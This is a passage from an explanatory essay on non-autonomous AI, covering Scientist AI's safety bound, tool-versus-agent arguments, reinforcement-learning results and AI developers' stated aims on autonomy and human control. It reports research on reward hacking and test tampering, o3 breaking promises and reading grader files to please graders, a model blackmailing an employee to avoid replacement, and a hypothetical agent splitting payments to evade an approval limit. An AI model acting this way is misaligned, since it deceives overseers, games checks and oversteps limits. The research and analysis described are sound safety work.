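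The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands by their training score, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. The result is:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Before training, dangerous predictors make up at most R_shell of any band. Training can multiply that share by at most C_bad. Since the trained predictor must fall in some band, its chance of being dangerous is at most R_shell × C_bad. This bound holds at every training step, so it also covers a predictor whose developers stop training early.

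If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. With the same R_shell and a C_bad of 100 million, the limit is one in ten, which is too high to be reassuring. If C_bad is above a billion, the limit exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so it holds in all three cases. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. The safety case therefore depends on their informal arguments that both are small.

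For R_shell, they argue that serious harm requires many matching errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. They call this figure illustrative and don't assume independence in the theorem.

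Independence is the weak point, because one fault can cause thousands of matching errors. A predictor that had never learned that messages can slowly worsen somebody's depression would approve all 10,000 messages. If one predictor in 1,000 had that fault, R_shell would be at least 1 in 1,000, provided the messages then did enough harm. Bengio and colleagues require training to include plenty of questions about safety. This should lower the scores of predictors with such a fault and make it less common among those with good scores, but nobody knows by how much.

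For C_bad, they argue that nothing in training pushes towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. This removes the most obvious reason to expect a large multiplier, but it doesn't show that the multiplier is small, because training also favours some kinds of network over others that score equally well. A network that forecasts what generals and chess players will do may need something like planning inside it, and researchers don't know how often that planning would start to influence its other answers.

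Bengio and colleagues propose a test in which researchers train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Finding none would not prove the claim, because dangerous predictors could be too rare to show up in the sample. If one in a billion were dangerous, researchers would have to sample about a billion before they could expect to see one.

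They also offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad. With unlimited computation, the predictor would approach the posterior, so using it would be safe if using the posterior were safe. This argument does not involve C_bad, but no real training run has unlimited computation.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts, hidden goals and unspoken knowledge

When a forecast can change the event it predicts, more than one answer may be accurate. Suppose publishing a 10% chance that a bank will fail would keep its customers calm and leave the risk at 10%, while publishing 90% would start a panic and raise the risk to 90%. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor estimates what would follow from each possible answer, and the scaffold then chooses among the accurate ones by a written rule, such as preferring the one with less harm. Sometimes no answer would be accurate,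 as when a forecast of 50% or more would send drivers to other roads and cut the risk of a traffic jam to 20%, while any lower forecast would leave it at 80%. The scaffold can then publish the forecast with the smallest error, which here is 50%.

This gives the predictor no reason to prefer either outcome for the bank, but a person or the scaffold still has to choose which forecast to publish. If the scaffold automatically publishes 10%, it helps to save the bank without a person making that decision, even though a person wrote the rule. A fully non-autonomous version would show somebody both forecasts and let them choose. The method also requires accurate estimates of what would follow from answers the system never gives, which Fornasiere and colleagues describe as an open problem.

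Another objection is that a goal-seeking process could form inside the network during training, even without a reward for it. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process could cause serious harm only by making the predictor err in a coordinated way on questions about safety. Those errors would worsen its training score, and predictors that make them should be rare among those with similar scores. The predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes long schemes harder to carry out.

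The 2025 proposal said that Scientist AI would have no awareness of its own situation. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the proposal argued that a powerful hypothesis generator would probably form hypotheses about itself and might acquire the equivalent of lasting goals. The 2026 design depends much less on the predictor's ignorance, since the predictor must forecast the effects of its own answers. Its safety therefore rests on the claim that training gives the predictor no reason to use that knowledge. This is more realistic than relying on ignorance, but it requires more of the training process.

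The last objection concerns knowledge that a network uses internally but that doesn't appear in its answers. Researchers call extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, a network might detect fraud from patterns in a company's accounts and still answer as a typical accountant would. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, describes Scientist AI as an attempt to make a model's actual beliefs available to direct questions. A user could ask whether the accounts are fraudulent, instead of what an accountant would say about them. The explainer also has to state its reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor's answer has to follow from the probabilities it assigns to those reasons.

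Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, since a network may contain information that it cannot express in words. They argue that such information would be dangerous only if it led to coordinated errors, which the theorem covers. Their replies to the concerns about hidden goals and unexpressed information both depend on the same two unmeasured numbers.

### What the argument leaves out

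The theorem covers only the danger that the predictor develops harmful goals. It doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, and honest answers would be more useful to a poisoner than unreliable ones. The guardrail is there partly because of this danger. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but this can be true only of the risk from hidden goals.

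The theorem also does not cover isolated honest mistakes, agents built on the predictor, groups of interacting predictors, or data deliberately selected to steer the predictor's answers. LawZero describes such agents as a direction of its current research, so the part of its plan that would act in the world has no safety proof. The designers must also define the harm that the guardrail should look for. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition robust enough to withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. They argue that their own definition can be imperfect because training never optimises against it.

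The most practical gap is the lack of a finished algorithm for rewriting the text. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but not how to do it across a dataset the size of the internet. An automatic system would have to sort billions of sentences, and its mistakes would enter the data as facts. If developers used an ordinary language model for the sorting, they would be relying on the kind of system they want to replace. They also could not save effort by starting from an existing language model, except as an experiment, because the design calls for a new network with random initial settings.

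### Outside criticism and tests so far

Most outside criticism seems to concern the 2025 proposal, and there appears to be no detailed independent critique of the theorem yet. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an undated forum post, raises three objections: the system's answer to a question such as how to cure cancer might include building an agent to do it; a system that never acts cannot learn what causes what; and a team that restricts its AI in this way will fall behind teams that let theirs explore.

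The cancer objection applies to the whole system more than to the predictor, which only returns probabilities. A user could still ask whether building a certain agent would lead to a cure, and might build it if the probability were high. The guardrail is supposed to assess that risk, but in the end a person would have to refuse.

It is a fair objection that observation alone often cannot distinguish a cause from a coincidence, but the predictor could learn from experiments that other people run. For example, it could learn what the AI support caused in the randomised Swedish mammography trial just by reading the results. In the discussion below the post, a commenter adds that causes usually come before their effects and that people's causal language is usually right. The author replies that this would make the system an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist. That underrates the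 system, which could combine existing experiments in new ways and recommend further ones, though it would have to wait for people to carry them out. To the objection about falling behind, Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search and use tools while the predictor stays neutral.

*AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) is more favourable, and presents Scientist AI as one part of a larger arrangement that also needs independent verification and operational controls. This fits the theorem better than some of Bengio's own statements do. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he said he was more convinced than ever that people could build "completely trustworthy" machines. The theorem's limit depends on two unknown numbers, so it cannot justify that much confidence.

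Experiments could show whether Scientist AI works, but LawZero does not seem to have published any on the predictor. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experimental paper, which tested ordinary language models and so provides no evidence either way. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during one sentence, and the models could often identify which sentence it was. This matters for safety because some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to tell when it is in training.

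Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with each component being tested at increasing scale. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components. MATS, a research training programme, invites researchers on its *LawZero* page to work on contextualization and uncertainty estimation, so both are still unfinished.

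According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first would be a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's proposed action could cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. A successful demonstration would show that the predictor is useful, but it would be weaker evidence that the predictor has no hidden goals, because a predictor with hidden goals might also block harmful actions during a test.

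## How a system that only answers becomes one that acts

Somebody can turn a predictor such as Scientist AI into part of an agent without changing the predictor. They only have to write a program that queries it for the action most likely to succeed and then takes that action. An advisory system might also recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. Training by trial and error may also give a model goals that nobody meant it to have, which is harder to prevent because it can happen even if nobody wants an agent.

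### A loop around a predictor

Suppose the firm with the invoice system has overpaid a supplier by €13,050 and wants the money back. It could email a reminder, phone the supplier's accounts department, or deduct the sum from its next payment. An employee asks a predictor how likely each is to recover the money within a month, and it answers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The employee could read these figures and decide what to do. Alternatively, a scaffold could run this loop:

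1. Ask the predictor, for each action, how likely the money is to come back if the firm takes it.
2. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
3. Add the result to the record that the predictor receives with each question.
4. Stop if the money has come back, and otherwise return to step 1.

On the first pass, the scaffold makes the deduction, and the supplier disputes it and demands full payment. With this added to the record, the predictor gives 0.1 for the reminder, 0.6 for the phone call and 0.05 for another deduction. The scaffold therefore makes the phone call, and the whole system is now an agent.

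A programmer could write this loop in about ten lines of code if the connections to the bank and telephone already existed. The predictor's internal numbers stay the same throughout, and its answers change only because the record does. The goal is in the loop, so if the programmer changed "highest" to "lowest" in step 2, the loop would use the same predictor to avoid getting the firm's money back. Karnofsky found it reassuring that a programmer could make a system display a plan instead of carrying it out, but a programmer could make the opposite change just as easily.

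The loop can be dangerous even if the predictor is honest, because it compares actions only by their chance of recovering the money. It would choose a threat scored at 0.8 over a phone call scored at 0.6, even if the threat ended a valuable contract. Prediction errors also matter more as the list of actions grows. Suppose another program proposes a million actions, nearly all useless, and the predictor badly overrates one in 10,000. About a hundred useless actions would then have inflated scores, and the loop might well pick one of them.

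A guardrail could block some bad choices, but someone would have to add it, just as someone had to write the loop, specify the goal and connect the bank account. Firms often have commercial reasons to make these connections, but the predictor can't make them itself.

### A plan that recommends an agent

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI might itself propose becoming an agent. If its owner asks for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool, which is clever and quick. For almost any goal, Armstrong says, the best plan would therefore be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". This might not be explicit in the plan, which could have that effect as a by-product or arrange for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

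Most of the argument works even if the tool doesn't want anything, though the title suggests that it does. Suppose a shopkeeper asks some software for the plan most likely to keep the shelves full. The software estimates a 60% chance of success if the shopkeeper checks the stock every week, 75% if an assistant does it every day, and 90% if the software orders the goods itself. It recommends the last plan because that plan has the highest score. If a plan using a competitor's program had scored 95%, the software would have recommended that one instead. To recommend itself, the software needs only a rule for ranking plans and a model of the world that includes itself.

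Armstrong also suggests that the tool might hide this part of its plan, depending on the preferences its designers gave it. Hiding it, like giving the answer that drives a patient to despair, would require a program that chooses its words for their effect on the reader. A participant in the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent", if we taboo the words?* considers such a program closer to an agent than a tool. Even if the software has no incentive to deceive, the shopkeeper could fail to notice that step 60 of a long plan gives the software a company credit card.

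One commenter replied to Armstrong that a tool told to do a finite job and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. Armstrong answered that a tool told to "suggest a plan and stop" could still suggest a plan that makes the tool an agent. This reply is right, but only for questions broad enough to have such a plan as an answer. A doctor who asks which of two drugs is safer, for example, will get the name of a drug. Armstrong also accepted that the argument certainly works in a toy example, and that the question is how far it generalises.

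Companies now sell agents, so a chatbot could sensibly advise a firm with hundreds of monthly invoices to buy one. The advice might be correct, provided that the score includes the cost of unchecked errors, but a person still has to accept it. Another commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Such gradual changes seem more likely than one dramatic proposal from the machine, and they don't require a very intelligent tool.

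### Branwen's case that agents learn more

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more useful than tools because people want results rather than advice. Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own actions, data and computation can learn more from the same resources.

The argument about data is the easiest to check. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a glue fails. Finding it to within about a degree takes roughly 1,000 tests at random temperatures, but only about ten if the laboratory always tests the middle of the remaining range. The reduction comes entirely from using earlier results to choose each test. Branwen cites theoretical results with the same pattern, in which the number of examples needed falls from about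 1/ε to about log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error.

Some skills are almost impossible to learn without such choices. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip a cup, so a record of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An arm that repeats and varies its best attempts can improve. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players and reached professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that were not in the human games.

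Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match the tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act. It also compares only performance, so it doesn't show that the agent would be equally safe.

The argument's weakness is its very broad use of "action". Branwen applies the word to a network's choices of which part of a picture to process further, how long to compute, and which photographs to train on. These choices can make a system much better, but they don't give it control over events outside the computer. A chatbot that makes thousands of them while composing an answer still leaves its user to decide what to do with the answer. Only the examples of experiments and exploration concern action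 in the world, and a person can often approve an experiment before it happens. In the glue example, a technician could review each of the ten suggested tests before running it. This would take time, but the method would still need only ten tests.

Branwen's arguments suggest that developers who avoid agents will give up some performance, and the amount probably varies a great deal by task. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relies on these arguments to conclude that agency "seems inevitable", which is a stronger claim than they support.

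### How Scientist AI would search without becoming an agent

Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection about falling behind by arguing that the scaffold can search and use tools while the predictor stays neutral. This response also answers a version of Branwen's argument. In an appendix to their paper, they assign the searching to people or to scaffold code that people can audit.

They set conditions on this arrangement. A search must help the predictor answer the current question more accurately, and the predictor may use the results only as information to take into account. New documents must first go through contextualization, the process that separates claims from facts. If the scaffold includes a trained component that chooses searches, that component must be trained to improve the predictor's training score rather than to achieve some effect in the world.

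The last condition addresses a danger Branwen lists for oracles, which is that a system can make questions easier to answer by changing the world. The predictor's training score depends on existing records, so controlling tomorrow's events would not improve it.

According to the appendix, the safety argument no longer applies if developers train the predictor on the results of its own interactions with the world. The loop that recovers the firm's €13,050 would stay within this limit if it only used the predictor, but not if the firm then adjusted the predictor to favour answers that had led to more money. The limit rules out much of the learning by trial and error that Branwen describes, so the question is how much developers lose by accepting it.

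### What recent training results show

Developers now train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For agents, each attempt can include many steps, such as opening files, running commands and reading error messages.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) compares two ways of doing this with Qwen-3.5-9B, a fairly small open model. The first rewarded only the final result, and the model improved on software repair tasks for 15 training steps but had fallen back to roughly its starting level by step 20. The second also checked intermediate steps, and the model improved steadily over all 30 training steps. The researchers suspect that rewarding only the outcome also rewards faulty steps that happen to precede a success. Acting can therefore teach a model a lot, as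 Branwen expected, but how much depends heavily on how well somebody can grade the actions.

A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about research and coding agents. It finds that the main obstacle is often the difficulty of checking agents' behaviour, rather than a lack of ability. The common failure is reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing the intended work, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. The survey also cites work in which small changes to the testing software changed how models ranked, so some reported gains may reflect the test more than the training.

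Trial and error also depends on the model already succeeding often enough to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten successes for training to reinforce. If it succeeds once in a billion, the same number of attempts will almost certainly produce none. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) investigates this dependence by changing, before reinforcement learning begins, how likely a model is to produce a particular string of text. Current language models get their starting ability mostly from predicting existing text, which is how a tool learns.

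It is also uncertain what the training improves. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) points out that a trained agent may do better because it reaches more promising situations, because it acts better in any given situation, or both. If an agent opens the right file first, the rest of a repair is easier, even if the agent writes no better code than before. Only better coding would help much if a person chose the file.

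Branwen was right that trial and error would become a major way to improve AI, including systems that only answer questions. A model can learn mathematics this way and then just display its proofs. The recent results don't show that the finished system must also act by itself.

### Whether capability brings goal-directedness

A model could get better at tasks without becoming more inclined to pursue goals. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how much of its ability a model uses towards a goal it has been given. Their score is:

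Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

For example, in one task a model has to measure toy blocks with an unreliable ruler and build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model could average 18 cm if it made full use of its measuring skill. If it averages 16.5 cm, it scores 0.5. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

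Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most scored below 1. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. One model wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then measured each block only once. Adding encouragement to the instructions helped only somewhat. GPT-4o was excellent at building towers when that was the whole task, but no better than other models when it had to both plan and build them, so more ability did not automatically mean more effort towards the goal.

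These models predate spring 2025. The researchers could not test reasoning models systematically because those models often invented the results of their own actions. The study also didn't compare any model before and after reinforcement learning. It is useful here mainly because it distinguishes skill from persistence, and a high score on a difficult task could come from more of either or both.

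A different approach is to look for goals that would be useful for almost any purpose, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same 76 tasks at each of 16 stages of its training, and another AI judged whether its answers showed this kind of behaviour. In one task, the model had to organise a climate conference that sceptics planned to attend, and the prompt asked about steps that people might not notice.

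| Stage of training | Tasks showing the behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 of 76 | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 29 of 76 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 35 of 76 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 of 76 | 11.8% |

The rate rose and then fell well below its starting point. A larger version of the model started at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%. This is evidence that more reinforcement learning does not always produce more power-seeking. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a checker for mathematics or code does little to reward acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown.

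But the test measures what the model writes in imaginary situations. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak. The researchers also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, so the limit may have cut off some later answers before they reached the relevant plan. The researchers' checks on the wording of the prompts would not detect this.

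### Models that learn to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that training can create an unintended goal. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training. They asked whether the model did what its developers intended or whatever it expected the grader to reward. The two usually look the same, because graders mostly reward what developers intend.

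The researchers separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

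| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern, as did harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law. When the documents set those three against one another, the results changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the late version had simply become better at absorbing documents.

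The increase was smaller and less certain in some coding environments, and all of the o3 results come from one training run. Training an open OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points, but similar training raised the shift in Kimi K2.5, another company's model, only from 2 to 15.

These results don't contradict the OLMo study, because training could make a model both less likely to write about avoiding shutdown and more likely to look for whatever gets a high mark. The o3 result is more worrying for non-autonomous AI, because pleasing a grader could be a useful habit in almost any kind of reinforcement learning, including training in which the model only produces answers.

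### Whether these are really goals

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. It cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and which users reported hid the shortcut. Nobody had asked it to cheat, but training had rewarded cheating that went unnoticed, which is close to the mechanism Højmark and colleagues studied. But a few incidents can't show that drive generally increases with capability.

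Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reject this account entirely. Ken Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra studies computer science at Oxford. They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue a story from its earlier parts. In their view, when an Anthropic model blackmailed an employee to avoid replacement, it was continuing a plot and had no aim of its own. People can reconsider their plans when events show that they make no sense. Archer and Suhendra think that language models cannot, and that tools, a body or the ability to learn from outcomes would not by themselves change this.

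Shalizi and Farrell use a similar image in the title of *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture* (2026). "Self-enacting" is the important word for anyone deciding what to connect to such a system. If a model continues a story about blackmailing an employee and a scaffold sends the resulting email, the employee receives a threat whether or not the model has an aim of its own.

A plot extender's apparent goals should change with the story, while a system with a lasting goal should pursue it in many settings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives some support to both views. The agent in the study coped well when researchers changed a task without making it harder, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals could influence it. The late version of o3 followed the grader's supposed wishes in several environments,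 a consistency that a story in each prompt would not easily explain.

In one example from the o3 study, the model wrote in its reasoning that OpenAI's leaders treated a broken commitment as a failure. It then called its own plan "explicit deception" and went ahead with it. Archer and Suhendra could reply that a model can write these words without understanding them. But the example suggests that a model may act against its instructions even when it can describe the conflict.

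### Which changes need somebody's decision

With both the loop and the plan, a person has to decide to connect the predictor to a bank account, or accept advice to do so, although a long plan may obscure what they are accepting. Training, by contrast, can produce agency that nobody asked for, because the developer chooses the tasks and the grader but not necessarily the resulting goal.

Agency alone doesn't give a system the means to act. If a model that seeks high marks can only display text, its user still decides what happens next, but the text may be flattering or misleading. If the same model has tools, it may use them in ways that nobody approved. In some of Højmark and colleagues' tests, versions of o3 searched for or read the grader's files in up to a third of attempts. The developers had given the models access to a computer to write code, and the models used it to find out how their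 work would be marked.

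## What AI developers say they are aiming for

OpenAI deliberately gave those versions of o3 a computer, because a model is more useful if it can run the code it writes. Most leading developers say they want AI to act. Most also say that people should stay in control, but hardly any say that a person should decide before each action.

### Extending people or doing their work

Both ambitions are older than today's AI companies. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. Licklider had recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his thinking time on preparation, such as finding data and plotting graphs. The engineer Douglas Engelbart had a similar aim in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), which describes an imagined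 architect designing a building at a screen with a computer's help.

Other researchers wanted machines to do the whole job. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Licklider thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most things, after an interim of human-computer partnership that could last ten years or 500.

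In 1997, the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated the same choice for ordinary software, in *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman wanted programs to show people their options and let them act quickly and undo their actions, so that they could predict what would happen and feel responsible for it. Maes replied that computers had become too complicated, and users too busy, for people to do everything themselves. She wanted software that learned users' habits and acted for them, in addition to a good interface. Most AI companies now say they want something close to what Maes described.

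### Autonomy as part of the goal

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and says it will try to build AGI directly. OpenAI had kept this definition as of August 2026.

"Highly autonomous" could describe what the systems are able to do or what their owners let them do. On the first reading, a system that could do most jobs unaided would be AGI even if a person approved every step. On the second, it would become AGI only when its owners let it act without approval. On either reading, OpenAI is trying to build a system that doesn't need a person, and the charter doesn't commit the company to keeping one involved.

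OpenAI has a nearer goal of the same kind. It said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Researchers choose each experiment based on the last one, so an automated researcher would be an agent. Someone could still approve each experiment, as the technician could with the glue tests, but OpenAI would then get less of the speed it wants from automation.

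The company's newer statement of principles uses the word "autonomy" differently. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promises to give users "the autonomy they need" and says they should be able to accomplish increasingly valuable tasks with OpenAI's services. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026), which compares this document with the charter, highlights his wish to give everyone access to AI so that power does not end up with a few. But giving users more autonomy can easily mean giving the software more too. For example, letting a program decide what stock to order frees a shopkeeper from having to think about it.

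Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, also names autonomy as a goal. Its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) is subtitled "Open Agentic Intelligence" and defines agentic intelligence as the ability of models to "autonomously perceive, plan, reason, and act" in complex environments. A technical report is narrower than a charter, since it describes the purpose of one model rather than its makers' aims for society. Still, *Kimi K2* presents autonomous action as where the whole field is heading.

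### Autonomy under human control

OpenAI also says, in *Built for broad benefit*, that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) becomes relative to people. The same post calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

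Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes OpenAI's proposal that AI companies agree on a series of capability thresholds. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of four.

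A limit based on this measure restricts capability rather than autonomy. A pure predictor, which only estimates probabilities, might score high enough to reach the limit, while a weaker model with access to thousands of bank accounts could stay below it. The post partly addresses this by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But monitoring puts a human on the loop at most, and a company could pass every threshold with systems that act all day without asking anyone for approval.

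Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes about "powerful AI" instead of AGI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and is more than a "smart thing you talk to". It can use a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and take any action that these allow. A system that only answers questions would not meet this definition. But the definition describes what Amodei expects, so it doesn't prove that he wants every such action to go unsupervised.

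Anthropic's clearest limit is on AI that builds AI. The Chinese-language news report *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (凤凰网, 2026) says that the company stated in early November that it would be unsafe for its model Claude to build the next frontier model by itself without substantial human oversight and understanding. This position still allows Claude to do most of the work if people supervise it well enough. Claude already wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

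*Levels of AGI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), grades AI systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. It leaves autonomy out of its definition of AGI and rates it on a separate scale, from tool to agent. A system could therefore reach the top grade for capability while people used it as a tool. In its products, however, Google is aiming for some autonomy. When the company introduced Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described agentic models as ones that can "take action on your behalf, with your supervision".

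Meta talks about AI as a way to extend people's abilities more than its rivals do. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg promised AI that would help each person pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with unnamed competitors who wanted to automate all valuable work. The contrast is mostly about who chooses the goals. An assistant that pursues its owner's goals can still act autonomously, for example by booking and paying for a holiday by itself.

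### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has written the most specific rules. When it set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman in 2025, it said the team would pursue "humanist superintelligence" that works in the service of people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

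Suppose the firm with the invoice system requires approval for payments above €10,000, and a genuine bill for €14,500 is due while the clerk is on holiday. The system could pay it on time by sending two payments of €7,250, and a model trained only to finish its tasks might well do so. Microsoft's draft would require the system to leave the bill unpaid. But the draft would still allow it to pay every bill below €10,000 without asking, if the firm had told it to do that. Putting control above autonomy restricts the system only when the two conflict, which they usually don't.

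Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it. It plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

### A developer that does not want its system to act

LawZero is the clearest case of a developer whose main design, a predictor, has no means of acting. It has no finished product, so it has much less influence over what people use than any of the companies above. Its research also covers agents built on the predictor, so even LawZero aims to make prediction trustworthy first rather than to keep AI from ever acting.

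Other developers sell many systems that only answer or advise, such as ordinary chatbots without tools, but they treat this as one way to use a model. None of the documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft described here presents limiting AI to answering and advising as a goal.

### Staying in control is not the same as approving each action

Developers can keep a promise that people will stay in control and still build systems that act on their own. Control can mean that people choose the goals, set limits, watch the system, or switch it off, and people can do all of these with a system that carries out thousands of actions unasked. The table shows how the developers' promises apply to the invoice system.

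| What the developer promises | Developer | Could the system still pay suppliers without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| People decide the future of society | OpenAI, Meta | Yes |
| Enough safeguards before each rise in capability | OpenAI | Yes, once the safeguards exist |
| People oversee and understand how AI builds new AI | Anthropic | Yes, because paying bills is a different task |
| Users supervise what the system does for them | Google | Yes, if supervising means reading the log |
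| The system accepts shutdown and keeps to its rules | Microsoft | Yes, within the rules |
| The predictor only returns probabilities | LawZero | No |

These promises can still matter a great deal. Being able to switch off its AI systems puts a society in a much better position, even if nobody approves the individual payments those systems make. The promises protect people from permanent loss of control, while non-autonomous AI would also protect them from bad actions that nobody checked.

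*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), by OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, sets out principles for a blog on which staff give their own views. One is that human institutions should keep the leading role in directing world affairs. Another is that when AI systems take high-stakes actions affecting bystanders, someone should be able to trace those actions to a responsible person or organisation. This second principle assumes that AI will take high-stakes actions. Tracing an action afterwards helps an injured bystander get compensation, but it doesn't require the responsible person or organisation to have known about the action beforehand.

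### The dispute of November 2026

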